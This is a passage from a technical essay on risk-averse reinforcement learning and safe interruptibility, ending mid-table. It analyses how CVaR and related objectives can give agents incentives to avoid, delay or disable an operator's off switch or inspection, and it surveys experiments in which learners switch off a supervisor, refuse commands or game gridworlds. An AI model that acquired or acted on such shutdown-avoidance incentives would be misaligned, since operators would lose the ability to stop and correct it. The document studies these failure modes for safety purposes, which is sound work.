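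Neural networks also introduce errors. Luo (2024), in *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk*, notes that existing methods can produce crossed quantiles, where, for example, the estimate for the 5% quantile is higher than the estimate for the 10% quantile. A learner that computes CVaR by averaging the lowest quantiles depends on this part of the distribution.

If a learner fits its distributions to complete observed returns, every interruption directly affects the tail, because those returns include whatever happened after the override.

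### Multi-step targets

The whisky grid also showed that a target built from several actual rewards depends on the actions carried out. A two-step target is $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+2},a')$, and the operator may have chosen the action between the two rewards, so interruptions can affect the learned values. Applying a risk measure to the target increases this effect.

In the earlier example, a state offers "carry on", worth 10, and "halt", worth 2. Suppose now that the operator forces a halt on 1% of visits, with no discounting and no immediate reward. The table shows the value that the estimate for the step leading to this state converges to.

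| Update rule | One-step target | Two-step target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10 | 9.92 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = -0.5$ | 10 | 9.14 |
| Asymmetric errors, $\kappa = 0.9$ | 10 | 8.71 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 10 | 8.40 |
| Worst case | 10 | 2 |

For ordinary Q-learning, the leak is small enough that an experimenter could easily miss it. If a step that avoids this state were worth 9, the ordinary learner would still enter it, but the learners that use asymmetric errors, CVaR or the worst-case rule would avoid it.

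*Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019) combines these features. It trains a trading agent with Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule and *eligibility traces*, which pass each error back to recently visited states and so blend targets of many lengths. It uses traces because the rewards from passive orders often arrive late. If a supervisor sometimes replaced this agent's orders, the losses that followed could lower its estimates for earlier decisions, and the effect would be stronger because the rule gives extra weight to bad surprises.

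Multi-step targets also change a risk-averse objective even without interruptions, because applying CVaR to the sum of two steps gives a different value from applying it at each step.

### Long-run methods

A recent method by Wang and colleagues extends Q-learning to tasks that never end. It keeps three running estimates: a threshold $v$ for the value-at-risk of the cost per period, a Q-table and a policy. The Q-update adds the transformed cost $v + (C - v)^+/(1-\phi)$ to the lowest Q-value in the next state, then subtracts a reference value to keep the Q-values from growing. For a fixed $v$, this update does not depend on whether the agent is overridden.

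The threshold is a different matter. After each observed cost $C$, it moves by

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\big(\phi - \mathbb{1}\{C \le v\}\big),$$

where the last term is 1 if the cost was at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold therefore tracks the costs of what the system actually did, including during overrides. Wang and colleagues do not discuss interruptions, but the consequence is easy to calculate. Let $\phi = 0.95$, and suppose the operator halts the machine in 3% of periods, each of which costs more than any ordinary period. The halts take up 3 of the 5 percentage points above the threshold. Only the worst 2% or so of ordinary periods now lie above it, where 5% did before, so the learner overlooks some expensive periods that it was meant to reduce.

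If the halts make up more than 5% of periods, the threshold rises into the range of their costs. The cost of every ordinary period then falls below the threshold and is transformed to the same value, $v$. The learner can no longer distinguish low-cost ordinary actions from high-cost ones, which is the same failure as in the grid with a budget of −100.

Safe interruptibility creates a second difficulty for these methods. As $\theta$ rises towards 1, the share of data in an interrupted state that comes from the learner's own choices shrinks towards zero. Wang and colleagues report that a 2025 method by Rojas and Lee, which learns the CVaR of the reward per period, converges only if updates stay balanced across states and actions. Overrides that become steadily more reliable would upset that balance. Wang and colleagues' own analysis allows the share of some updates to shrink to zero. They intended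 this to cover fading exploration, but it may also make their Q-estimates more robust to overrides.

Delage also covers a long-run version of nested risk. Its update uses only the latest reward, the next state and the table, so it has no threshold through which observed interruptions could affect the update. When he presented it in August 2025, the simple version worked in his tests but had no proof of convergence. He and Wang had proved convergence for a second version, which needs a simulator and a state that the system can reach from any state in one step.

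## CVaR policy gradients trained on interrupted episodes

Q-learning can be unaffected by an override because its target never includes the forced action. But REINFORCE adjusts the probability of every action according to the return of the whole episode, so if the operator stopped the trip, the update uses the return of the stopped trip.

A short calculation shows what this does to the policy. Suppose overrides depend only on the state, and let $\phi$ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters. The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's probabilities, the override probabilities and the policy's probabilities for the actions the learner chose itself. Only the last group depends on $\phi$, so

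$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[Z] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ Z \sum_{t \in F} \nabla_\phi \log \pi(a_t|s_t) \Big],$$

where $Z$ is the return and $F$ is the set of steps without an override. Each term $\nabla_\phi \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$ is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more probable. The formula gives the exact gradient of the return with interruptions included, so a learner that follows it will avoid interruptions wherever that raises its average return. If the program also counts forced actions in the sum, a low return makes "halt" less probable as the learner's own choice, but the interruption still affects $Z$.

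Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy search is safely interruptible. A year later, Leike and colleagues listed policy gradients and Sarsa among the methods that are not, though they added that a simple modification sometimes fixes such methods. Langlois and Everitt tested an evolution strategy, which also scores whole episodes, and it disabled the off switch. In their test with three options, the mechanism depended on the policy, so its probabilities also change with $\phi$. The formula above omits that effect, which probably explains why REINFORCE failed to exploit the mechanism there.

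### The gradient of CVaR

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out the corresponding gradient for static CVaR. If $\nu$ is the value-at-risk of the return at level $\alpha$, then

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ (Z - \nu) \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi(a_t|s_t) \;\Big|\; Z \le \nu \Big].$$

This follows quickly from the threshold formula for CVaR. At the best threshold $b = \nu$, a small change in $b$ makes no difference to the result, so we can hold $b$ fixed and apply the REINFORCE calculation to the shortfall below it.

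In practice, the program runs $N$ episodes and sorts their returns from lowest to highest. It uses the return in position $\alpha N$ (rounded up) as its estimate of $\nu$, and gives each episode at or below that return a weight of $Z - \nu$. It multiplies each weight by the episode's sum of gradients, sums the results and divides by $\alpha N$. Every weight is zero or negative, so the update directly makes actions only less probable, and good actions become more probable because their alternatives become less so.

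Subtracting $\nu$ is essential. In an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting any constant from the return leaves the average update unchanged. For CVaR, changing the policy also moves the edge of the tail, and only subtracting $\nu$ accounts for this. Without the subtraction, if every return were positive, the update would make the actions in the worst episodes *more* probable. Tamar and colleagues show that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large.

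They tested their method on Tetris with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1,000 games per update. The resulting policy had a lower average score but did better in its worst games, mainly by avoiding deep wells, which score highly when filled but make the stack higher.

### One batch with frequent interruptions

A batch of the same size for the warehouse robot has 1,000 trips, and with $\alpha = 0.05$ the update uses the worst 50. The operator interrupts each trip with probability 0.1, or about 100 trips per batch. Returns from uninterrupted trips are uniformly distributed between 80 and 100. Every interrupted trip returns less than 80, so all 50 trips in the update are interrupted ones.

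Suppose first that every interrupted trip returns 0. The 50th-lowest return is then 0, so each of the 50 trips has a weight of $0 - 0 = 0$, and the whole gradient is zero. The update excludes the 900 or so uninterrupted trips because their returns are too high, even though some of them might contain evidence that a different route or a disabled switch prevents interruptions. Ruling out interruption would raise the objective by the full loss $L$, but the update leaves the policy unchanged.

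The gradient is nonzero only if fewer than 50 trips end in interruption, which has a probability of about three in a billion per batch.

The theory by Tamar and colleagues assumes continuous returns. For discrete rewards, they suggest adding a tiny amount of random noise to the total, but they say the issue matters little in practice and saw no problem in Tetris, where scores vary a good deal. For an off switch, the noise changes the result. If it is uniform between 0 and $w$, the tail becomes the lower half of the interrupted trips, with an average weight of $-w/4$. The gradient now points away from whatever makes interruption likely, although it is very small when $w$ is small. The Adam optimiser divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it could turn this tiny gradient into steps of ordinary size.

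Now suppose interrupted trips have different returns. Each trip lasts 100 steps and consists of two jobs. The small job takes 20 steps and pays 10 points on completion, and the large one takes 80 steps and pays 90. The robot can do them in either order for a total of 100. The operator interrupts 10% of trips, at a random step. If the robot currently does the small job first on three trips out of four, a typical batch looks like this:

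| | Small job first | Large job first |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 750 | 250 |
| Interrupted trips | 75 | 25 |
| Interrupted trips returning 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Interrupted trips returning 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Interrupted trips returning 90 | 0 | 5 |

The 50th-lowest return is 10, so the 35 trips that returned 0 have a weight of −10 and all others have a weight of zero. Those 35 include 2% of the trips with the small job first and 8% of those with the large job first. The update therefore makes the robot more likely to do the small job first, and repeating it until the robot always does so raises the CVaR from 3 to 6. The average return falls from 91.05 to 90.8, so a risk-neutral learner would put the large job first.

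Earning something early is a harmless response to an off switch, but the learner finds it only if it already does the small job first more than half the time. Otherwise, at least half of the interrupted trips return 0 and fill the tail, so the gradient vanishes again.

If the robot instead earns a steady 1 point per step, the threshold falls at about 50 points. A trip stopped after step 10 has a weight of −40, one stopped after step 40 has −10, and one stopped after step 60 has zero. The update therefore pushes the robot to be stopped later. The robot could do this by leaving the yard until last or by delaying the operator's signal, and for the same stopping time both would get the same weight.

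When returns are unequal, being stopped less often also raises the CVaR. Reducing interruptions from 10% to 8% of trips raises it from 25 to about 31, because the tail then includes trips that were stopped later.

### The same batch with rarer interruptions

If the interruption probability falls to 0.03 and interrupted trips again return 0, about 30 trips are interrupted, and the other 20 in the tail are the worst ordinary trips. The 50th-lowest return is about 80.4, so each interrupted trip has a weight of −80.4, while the ordinary trips in the tail have weights between −0.4 and 0.

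Interruptions thus account for about 99.8% of the total weight in the update. After division by $\alpha N = 50$, each interrupted trip contributes about −1.6. In an ordinary policy gradient that subtracts the mean return of 87.3 and divides by 1,000, the same trip would contribute about −0.087, so its contribution to the CVaR update is 18 times as large.

A learner whose operator interrupts 10% of trips therefore gets no training signal, while one whose operator interrupts 3% gets a signal that is almost entirely about interruptions. A team might see that a robot doesn't try to avoid its off switch throughout early training and conclude that the method is safe. If the robot then improved for some other reason, or the operator began to interrupt less often, the incentive to avoid interruption would appear.

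The change isn't perfectly sharp, because the number of interruptions varies between batches. At an interruption probability of 0.06, the true gradient is zero, but about 8% of batches contain fewer than 50 interruptions. Each of those batches produces a large update away from the behaviour in the interrupted trips.

This pushes the policy in a consistent direction only if the learner's actions affect the chance of interruption. If the operator stops trips at random, the interrupted trips contain the same mix of behaviour as the rest, and their contributions to the gradient average out to zero over many batches. They don't cancel within a single batch, where 30 trips with weights near −80 can easily obscure what the learner could have learned about its ordinary work.

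### Blindness to success

The vanishing gradient also occurs in tasks without off switches. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call a tail in which all returns are equal a *tail barrier*. If the barrier covers a fraction $\beta > \alpha$ of episodes, the CVaR gradient is zero. Learning can then stall because the program discards every episode with a higher return, which they call *blindness to success*.

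They bound the chance of escaping within $n$ updates by $n e^{-2N(\beta - \alpha)^2}$. With 400 episodes per update, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the chance is below one in ten million even after a million updates. For the robot's batch, where $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.7% per update, so it guarantees nothing after about 150 updates. The exact probability is three in a billion per update, or roughly 0.3% over a million updates.

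Their main example is a maze with a short and a long route to a target worth 16 points. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route takes points from the agent, 32 on average. The short route has the better average return, and the long one has the better CVaR at level 0.05. The standard method of Tamar and colleagues learned neither route. Its agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes were all ones in which the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target. They all returned −32, so the gradient was zero.

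The remedy has two parts. The first, *soft risk*, starts training with a risk level of 1, so that all episodes count, and lowers it steadily to $\alpha$ over the first 80% of training. The second is a sampler that produces difficult conditions (more guards, in the maze) more often than they naturally occur and reweights the episodes to compensate. With soft risk alone, the agent learned the short route, and with the sampler alone, it remained blind to success. With both, it learned the long route. Greenberg and colleagues report that larger batches or a start from an ordinary policy gradient would not have solved the problem.

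They also tested the combined method on a driving game with $\alpha = 0.01$, in which the car ahead occasionally brakes hard. The method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the alternatives. The standard CVaR method did worse there than risk-neutral training, even when measured by CVaR.

In the maze, the successful agent learned to go around the guard. If the guard had been an operator who stopped robots to inspect them as they passed, the same training would have taught the agent to avoid inspection. Blindness to success happens to make a tail-focused learner effectively indifferent to frequent interruptions, so an engineer who fixes this blindness to improve performance also restores the incentive to avoid them.

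For the batch with an interruption probability of 0.1, the soft-risk schedule keeps the risk level above 0.1 for the first 76% of training. During that time, the update includes both ordinary and interrupted trips, so it can compare them. If the robot reduces its interruptions to below 5% of trips before the schedule ends, the gradient never vanishes. The sampler could strengthen the effect if its adjustable conditions included how often the operator intervenes, because it would tend to sample more interventions, which produce the worst returns.

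Small values of $\alpha$ also waste data, because an update at $\alpha = 0.05$ discards 95% of the episodes. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still describes this inefficiency as a significant challenge and uses quantile gradients to reduce it.

### Weighting every episode by its rank

*A policy gradient approach for optimization of smooth risk measures* (2022) criticizes CVaR for giving the same weight to every part of the tail and none to the rest. A designer can instead choose a function $w$, where $w(p)$ is the share of the total weight given to the worst fraction $p$ of episodes. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives $w(p) = \min(p/\alpha, 1)$ for CVaR.

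Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, trained learners with a smoother choice due to Wang,

$$w(p) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \eta\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A positive $\eta$ stresses bad episodes. If interrupted episodes are the worst ones and each loses $L$, they lower the objective by $w(p)L$. The table gives $w(p)$ for three objectives.

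| Share of episodes interrupted | Risk-neutral | Wang, $\eta = 0.5$ | CVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |

The Wang weighting increases the incentive to avoid interruption by a factor of two or three in the first two rows, and it has no flat region. A robot that reduces its interruptions from 50% to 10% by driving more carefully gains $0.47L$ of the $0.69L$ it could gain by disabling the switch, whereas under CVaR it would gain nothing from the same improvement. For a designer who wants some risk aversion and an off switch, a mild weighting like this looks considerably safer than a sharp cut-off.

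It also seems to work well as a training method. Markowitz and colleagues tested it on six simulated robot tasks from OpenAI's Safety Gym, with five training runs per task. The learner earned more total reward and caused fewer adverse events than PPO and a related method in five tasks with $\eta = 0.5$, and in the sixth with $\eta = 0.25$. They attribute this partly to more exploration and partly to constant attention to weak points, because once the learner has dealt with one problem, another takes its place in the tail. Once a robot has dealt with its other failures, the next problem it learns to avoid might be interruption by its operator.

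Their update differs from that of Tamar and colleagues in a way that matters for off switches. It multiplies each episode's return, minus a baseline, by a weight that depends on the episode's rank. They derive it by dropping terms that they argue average to zero. Those terms include the policy's effect on the ranks, which averages to zero only if $w$ is a straight line. For CVaR, this missing effect is why $\nu$ is the only correct baseline.

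Their program instead uses the estimated average return as the baseline. Suppose it applied the CVaR weighting to the batch in which 10% of trips are interrupted and each of those returns 0. The average return is about 81, so each trip in the tail would have a weight proportional to −81, whereas the correct gradient gives it a weight of 0. The learner would therefore move away from interruption when it should not. Two programs described as optimising CVaR could respond differently to the same switch, with one learning to avoid it and the other unaffected by it.

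### Length limits in language-model training

Developers train many language models with policy gradients that score whole responses. Each response is an episode, each *token* (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the reward usually comes at the end. Programs stop responses that exceed a maximum length, so developers must decide how to score an interrupted episode.

Cutting off a response at a fixed limit is only an analogy for human interruption, because no person judges whether to stop the response and the developer is usually happy for the model to learn to finish in time. But an off switch raises the same choice between counting a cut-off as a failure and leaving it out.

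*DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes both options. It builds on *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which samples several responses to the same question and scores each by

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns −1. By default, the team penalized responses that ran over the length limit, so sound reasoning could count as a failure just because it was long. Leaving cut-off responses out of the update, which they called *overlong filtering*, raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 30 to 36.

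The team later added a gradual penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls linearly to −1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1. The table lists the scores after the team added each change.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| plus overlong filtering | 36 |
| plus a higher limit on how fast rare tokens can gain probability | 38 |
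| plus the gradual length penalty | 41 |
| plus equal weight for every token | 42 |
| plus replacement of questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

The 6-point gain from filtering suggests that treating a cut-off as a failure can substantially harm a model's learning. The team added its changes in only one order, so the result doesn't show how much filtering would have helped after the others. Filtering also resembles deleting interrupted episodes, which can introduce bias. The gradual penalty then deliberately restored an incentive to avoid the cut-off. That is reasonable for a length limit, but an operator would not want a model to have a similar incentive to avoid an off switch.

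Later projects reuse parts of this recipe. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long responses, adopts three of its changes but not the length penalty. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default algorithm, with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer, placed between set markers, is correct. A response cut off before its final answer would presumably count as wrong.

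The last change in the table deals with a version of the tail barrier. When all responses to a question have the same reward, every score $\hat{A}_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DAPO therefore keeps sampling until every question in the batch has responses with different rewards.

GRPO gives rare failures extra weight because it divides by the standard deviation. If one of 16 responses runs over the limit and the others are correct, the failure scores −3.87, compared with −1 for each failure when half of them fail. Without the division, the lone failure would score −1.875. A lone success among 15 failures scores +3.87, so GRPO is not risk-averse.

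A fully tail-focused objective would work badly with such rewards. If more than 5% of the responses to a question fail, the CVaR at level 0.05 is −1 regardless of the other responses, and the gradient is zero. If fewer fail, the whole gradient comes from the failures. A risk-seeking objective gives failures less weight. If each response has a 10% chance of being cut off and is otherwise correct, cut-offs reduce the share of correct responses by 10 percentage points. If only the best of four responses counts, they reduce the success rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so training would give the model almost no incentive to avoid the limit.

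Language models have also been tested on the off-switch grid. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues into text and ran four models on them, showing each model the grid and the available actions but not the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the highest score on the hidden measure of safe behaviour, 41.27. Its written reasoning treated the interruption cell as an object to collect and the shutdown as a sign that it had picked the object up. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on four of the grids, but not on the off-switch grid.

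## What experiments show about risk-averse learners and early termination

Three searches of the main preprint archive for machine learning on 4 December 2026 found no experiment that trains a risk-sensitive learner with an off switch, a human override or any other form of shutdown. The searches didn't cover the rest of the web, so such an experiment may exist. The nearest published work studies either risk-neutral learners that a supervisor can stop or risk-averse learners whose episodes end without a human decision, usually because the learner falls.

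### An off switch without risk aversion

The closest match is an experiment in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), where a "mother" supervises a learner, the "child", that earns a reward of its own. In some versions the mother stops the child, which interrupts its reward, and in others she corrects the child. The child can switch her off, which takes one step. It then collects its reward $r_o$ at every later step, for a discounted total of $\gamma r_o/(1-\gamma)$, or nine times $r_o$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

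The child also earns a reward for care when it serves the mother's requests. According to the paper's calculation, keeping her and switching her off are equally good when the reward for care is about 0.82 times the child's own reward, or about 4.9 if the child's own reward is 6. In simulations with an own reward of 6, the trained child frequently switched the mother off in all five runs of each stopping version. In the correcting versions, the probability of switching her off rounded to 0.00, presumably because a corrected child can keep earning rewards.

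This calculation compares expected values, so it describes a risk-neutral child. To test whether risk aversion adds anything, an experimenter needs a setting where the risk-neutral learner leaves the switch alone.

The off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues could provide one if interruptions were much rarer than the published rate of 50%. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42 if no interruption comes, while the detour over the disabling button takes 12 steps and returns 38. The detour therefore loses 4 points, as in the earlier calculation. If the interruption probability were between about 0.14% and 2.8%, a CVaR learner at level 0.05 would press the button and a risk-neutral learner would not.

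The learner in such a test would also need an update rule that lets interruptions affect the policy it learns, such as a CVaR policy gradient. A one-step Q-learner with correctly logged overrides would be indifferent to the button because of its update rule, and an experimenter could easily mistake that indifference for a result about risk aversion.

### Learners that can fall over

Risk-averse learners don't avoid the end of an episode as such. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows this in a grid with two cells that end the episode, a safe one and a high-risk one with a better average return. The experiment trained an agent in each of 30 separate runs, then tested each agent for 200 episodes at each of several CVaR levels. At low levels the agents went to the safe cell, and as the level rose they ended up in the risky one more often.

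Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the episode ends when a car reaches its goal. The car loses 10 points per step and gains 370 on arrival. Each step above the speed limit carries a 20% chance of losing another 25 points. A learner that maximised CVaR at level 0.1 stayed below the limit and arrived after 33 steps, with a mean return and a CVaR of 48.0. A risk-neutral learner arrived after 24 steps, 13 of them above the limit, with a mean return of 79.8 and a CVaR of 15.6. Here the risk-averse learner had longer episodes only because it drove more slowly.

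The main experiments use simulated walking robots that can fall. The method, O-RAAC, is *offline*, so it learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. It estimates the whole distribution of returns and picks actions with a high CVaR at level 0.1. In the one-legged Hopper and two-legged Walker tasks, an episode lasts up to 500 steps but ends at once if the robot tilts too far. The table gives the average number of steps before an episode ends. "Medium" data come from a half-trained robot and "expert" data from a fully trained one. O-D4PG is the closest risk-neutral counterpart of O-RAAC, and BEAR is another risk-neutral method.

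| Task and data | O-RAAC | O-D4PG | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 397 | 249 | 468 |
| Walker, expert | 432 | 405 | 463 |
| Hopper, medium | 499 | 359 | 481 |
| Hopper, expert | 494 | 268 | 431 |

O-RAAC stayed upright longer than O-D4PG in all four cases. The paper claims that it outlasted its competitors in general, but BEAR lasted longer in both Walker tasks. O-RAAC still had the higher CVaR there (751 against 517 on the medium data), so longer episodes don't guarantee a better tail. More risk aversion didn't always lengthen episodes either. On the medium Walker data, O-RAAC lasted 479 steps at the milder risk level of 0.25, 82 more than at 0.1.

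It is hard to say how much of the extra duration comes from an aversion to being cut off. Armengol Urpí and colleagues added a random penalty of 30 or 50 points, which applies with probability 0.1 on each step when the robot's tilt is at least half the angle at which it falls. Learning to avoid this penalty would also make the robot fall less often, even without an aversion to termination. An experiment on termination would have to leave the penalty out or apply it in states unrelated to falling.

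A learner can survive without doing its task well. In the same experiments, RAAC, which is O-RAAC without the component that imitates the recorded data, lasted all 500 steps on the expert Hopper data but earned only 475 points. O-RAAC earned 1,385 in 494 steps. RAAC's hopper was probably standing more or less still, and although an operator could easily stop such a robot, there would be little reason to run it.

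These figures also come from favourable conditions, since the researchers stopped each training run at the policy with the best CVaR. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) reports a CVaR of 109 from running O-RAAC with its default settings on the expert Walker data, compared with 1,172 in the original paper.

In the Walker and Hopper tasks, the fall is part of the environment, and the robot can prevent it only by keeping its balance. If an operator switched the robot off and the program logged this as a termination, the data would contain the same kind of short episode with nothing after it, and O-RAAC would have the same kind of incentive to avoid it. But the robot has no action that would disable or evade a switch, so its longer episodes are not evidence that it would tamper with one.

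Overrides would enter O-RAAC by another route, through its recorded training data. The policy starts with an action that imitates this data and then adjusts that action, with a weight of 0.25 on the adjustment in most of the robot experiments. If the recordings contained an operator's forced halts, the imitating part would learn to halt in the same places. Past interruptions would then have a lasting effect on the policy, which would violate safe interruptibility even though the effect is to make the robot stop on its own.

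### Hazards that don't end the episode

Ma and colleagues' own method, CODAC, also learns offline and estimates the distribution of returns. They tested it on a navigation task in which a point moves around a square towards a goal. The shortest path often crosses a circular danger zone, where each step carries a 10% chance of a 50-point penalty. An episode ends only when the point reaches the goal or after 100 steps, so crossing the zone can lower the return but doesn't end the episode. The training data came from a risk-neutral learner that regularly crossed the zone.

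| Training objective | Mean return | CVaR at 0.1 | Steps in the zone per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, level 0.1 | −6.05 | −14.73 | 0 |
| Wang weighting | −6.01 | −16.80 | 7 |
| Risk-neutral | −8.60 | −51.96 | 108 |

The CVaR version never entered the zone, although it was trained only on records from a learner that did. A learner can therefore develop an avoidance strategy that nobody demonstrated. If crossing the zone had risked a random stop by an inspector instead of a random fine, the same training would probably have produced a robot that took the long way round. The Wang weighting, which keeps some weight on every episode, was almost as safe and had a slightly better mean. This supports using a mild weighting when a designer wants caution without a sharp cut-off, though the evidence comes from only one small task.

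In a harder version with a simulated four-legged robot, the CVaR learner reduced the time in the danger zone from 936 steps to 348, but its mean return was slightly lower than the risk-neutral learner's (−456 against −433).

Ma and colleagues also used the Hopper, the Walker and a third simulated robot, HalfCheetah, whose episodes always last 200 steps. Training for CVaR gave a better CVaR than risk-neutral training in five of nine datasets. It did so in all three HalfCheetah datasets, where nothing can end the episode early, but in only two of the six where the robot can fall. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Ma and colleagues suggest that the mean and the CVaR are closely correlated in these data, and that estimates of CVaR vary more than estimates of the mean, which can make training unstable. A fall lowers a robot's average return so much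 that a risk-neutral learner already has a good reason to avoid it, and the same would be true of frequent shutdowns.

CODAC also handles interruptions in a way that has nothing to do with risk. To avoid trusting actions it has seldom seen, its theoretical version lowers the estimate for action $a$ in state $s$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\mu(a|s) - \hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)},$$

where $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the share of that action in the data and $\mu$ is a policy under comparison. Suppose a robot's own policy is to carry on 90% of the time and halt 10% of the time, and take that as $\mu$. Without interruptions the data have the same shares, and both corrections are zero. Now let an operator force a halt on 80% of visits. The share of "carry on" drops to 18% and its correction becomes 4, while "halt" gets a correction of −0.88, which raises its estimate. If carrying on is still the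 best action, the state as a whole now looks worse, so the robot has a reason to stay away from places where operators often intervene. This happens even if the program logs every override correctly, and it affects the risk-neutral version just as much.

Random episode lengths, which human interruptions would also cause, can further complicate the behaviour of risk-averse agents. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an objective that penalises volatile rewards, in a grid where most steps lose 1 point and some cells lose more. The paper reports that the optimal policies can be non-intuitive when the number of steps varies between episodes. Intuitively, a risk-averse agent would take a longer route around the bad cells.

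### A robot that refuses an order

The experiment in which a risk-averse machine comes closest to disobeying a person was run on a physical robot. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that follows speed and direction commands. Their variant of PPO learns a distribution of returns and summarises it with the Wang weighting. The policy takes the strength of the weighting as an input, so an operator can shift the robot's behaviour from risk-averse to risk-seeking while it is walking.

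In the hardware test, an operator ordered the robot to walk up a step at 1.2 metres per second. A refusal means the robot didn't try. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Dial setting | 27 cm step: refused, failed, succeeded | 41 cm step: refused, failed, succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2, 4, 2 | 6, 1, 0 |
| Neutral | 1, 6, 1 | 0, 7, 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 7, 0 |

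At the high step, the risk-averse robot often stood in front of the obstacle and did not respond to the command. This was sensible, because under the other two settings the robot tried to climb the step 14 times and never succeeded. At the low step the pattern is less clear, and with eight tries per setting, the differences between the neutral and the risk-averse robot could well be due to chance.

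In simulation, risk-averse settings led to fewer early terminations, but the robot followed its speed commands less closely. Schneider and colleagues trained each method only once for this comparison. They also tried CVaR in place of the Wang weighting, and it had the lowest return of the variants they tested, possibly because it ignores part of the distribution.

The robot's reward included points for following commands and a survival bonus for staying "alive". Risk aversion shifted the balance towards the survival bonus. Two baselines in the same paper were meant to produce a similar effect by changing the rewards directly. In one, the most cautious setting removed the reward for matching the commanded speed, and the robot learned to stop walking.

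The experiment shows that a risk-averse policy can override a human instruction when following it would probably lead to a bad return. But the instruction was to climb, and standing still was the safe choice, so the robot's caution would have favored obeying a command to halt. The same training might make a robot slow to halt where halting is dangerous, such as on a slope or in the middle of a jump, but nobody tested this.

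The operator's control over the dial never depended on the robot's behavior. During training, the program drew the dial setting at random along with the command, so the policy could not influence it and had no incentive to try. But the training method does not prevent learning from overrides. The version with the highest return built its targets from many actual steps, which let overrides affect the learned values. A version with one-step targets earned a lower return.

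### Termination by a dissatisfied observer

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues study a learner that an observer can stop, such as a self-driving car with an uncomfortable passenger. Each action in each state has a cost that the learner cannot see. The costs add up, and after step $h$ the observer ends the episode with probability

$$\rho\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t(s_t,a_t) - b\Big), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

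With $b = 5$, a passenger whose costs total 0 has a 0.7% chance of ending the trip at each step. The chance rises to 12% when the costs total 3 and to 50% when they total 5. Costs can be negative, so good driving can make up for an earlier mistake. The learner receives no reward after a termination.

The observer's decision depends on everything that has happened so far, but the learner needs to remember only one extra number, the total cost, just as it needs only the return budget for static CVaR. It can estimate the unknown costs both from terminations and from every step on which the observer did not intervene. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated cost of an action shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of times the learner has tried it. Their theoretical algorithm assumes the most favourable costs consistent with the data, and its average loss per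 episode relative to the best policy approaches zero.

The bound on that loss contains a factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is large when terminations are almost certain or almost impossible. If the lowest termination probability is 1% instead of 50%, $\sqrt{\kappa}$ is about five times as large. CVaR adds the most weight to rare interruptions, which are also the hardest to learn from.

For larger problems, the researchers built a policy-gradient method called TermPG. It estimates the costs with three neural networks and uses the lowest estimate. It also feeds the accumulated cost to the policy and discounts future rewards by the estimated probability that the agent is still operating. The researchers tested TermPG on four small arcade games and a driving game in which the car earns points for overtaking. In one version of the driving game, the simulated passenger dislikes the car collecting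 coins. For another version, five people watched recorded drives and ended them in situations of "continual discomfort". A model fitted to 512 of these terminations then simulated the passenger.

The table gives average rewards over five training runs for both driving tasks and one of the arcade games. The rewards exclude any penalties added for training.

| Method | Driving, coins | Driving, human model | Breakout |
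|---|---|---|---|
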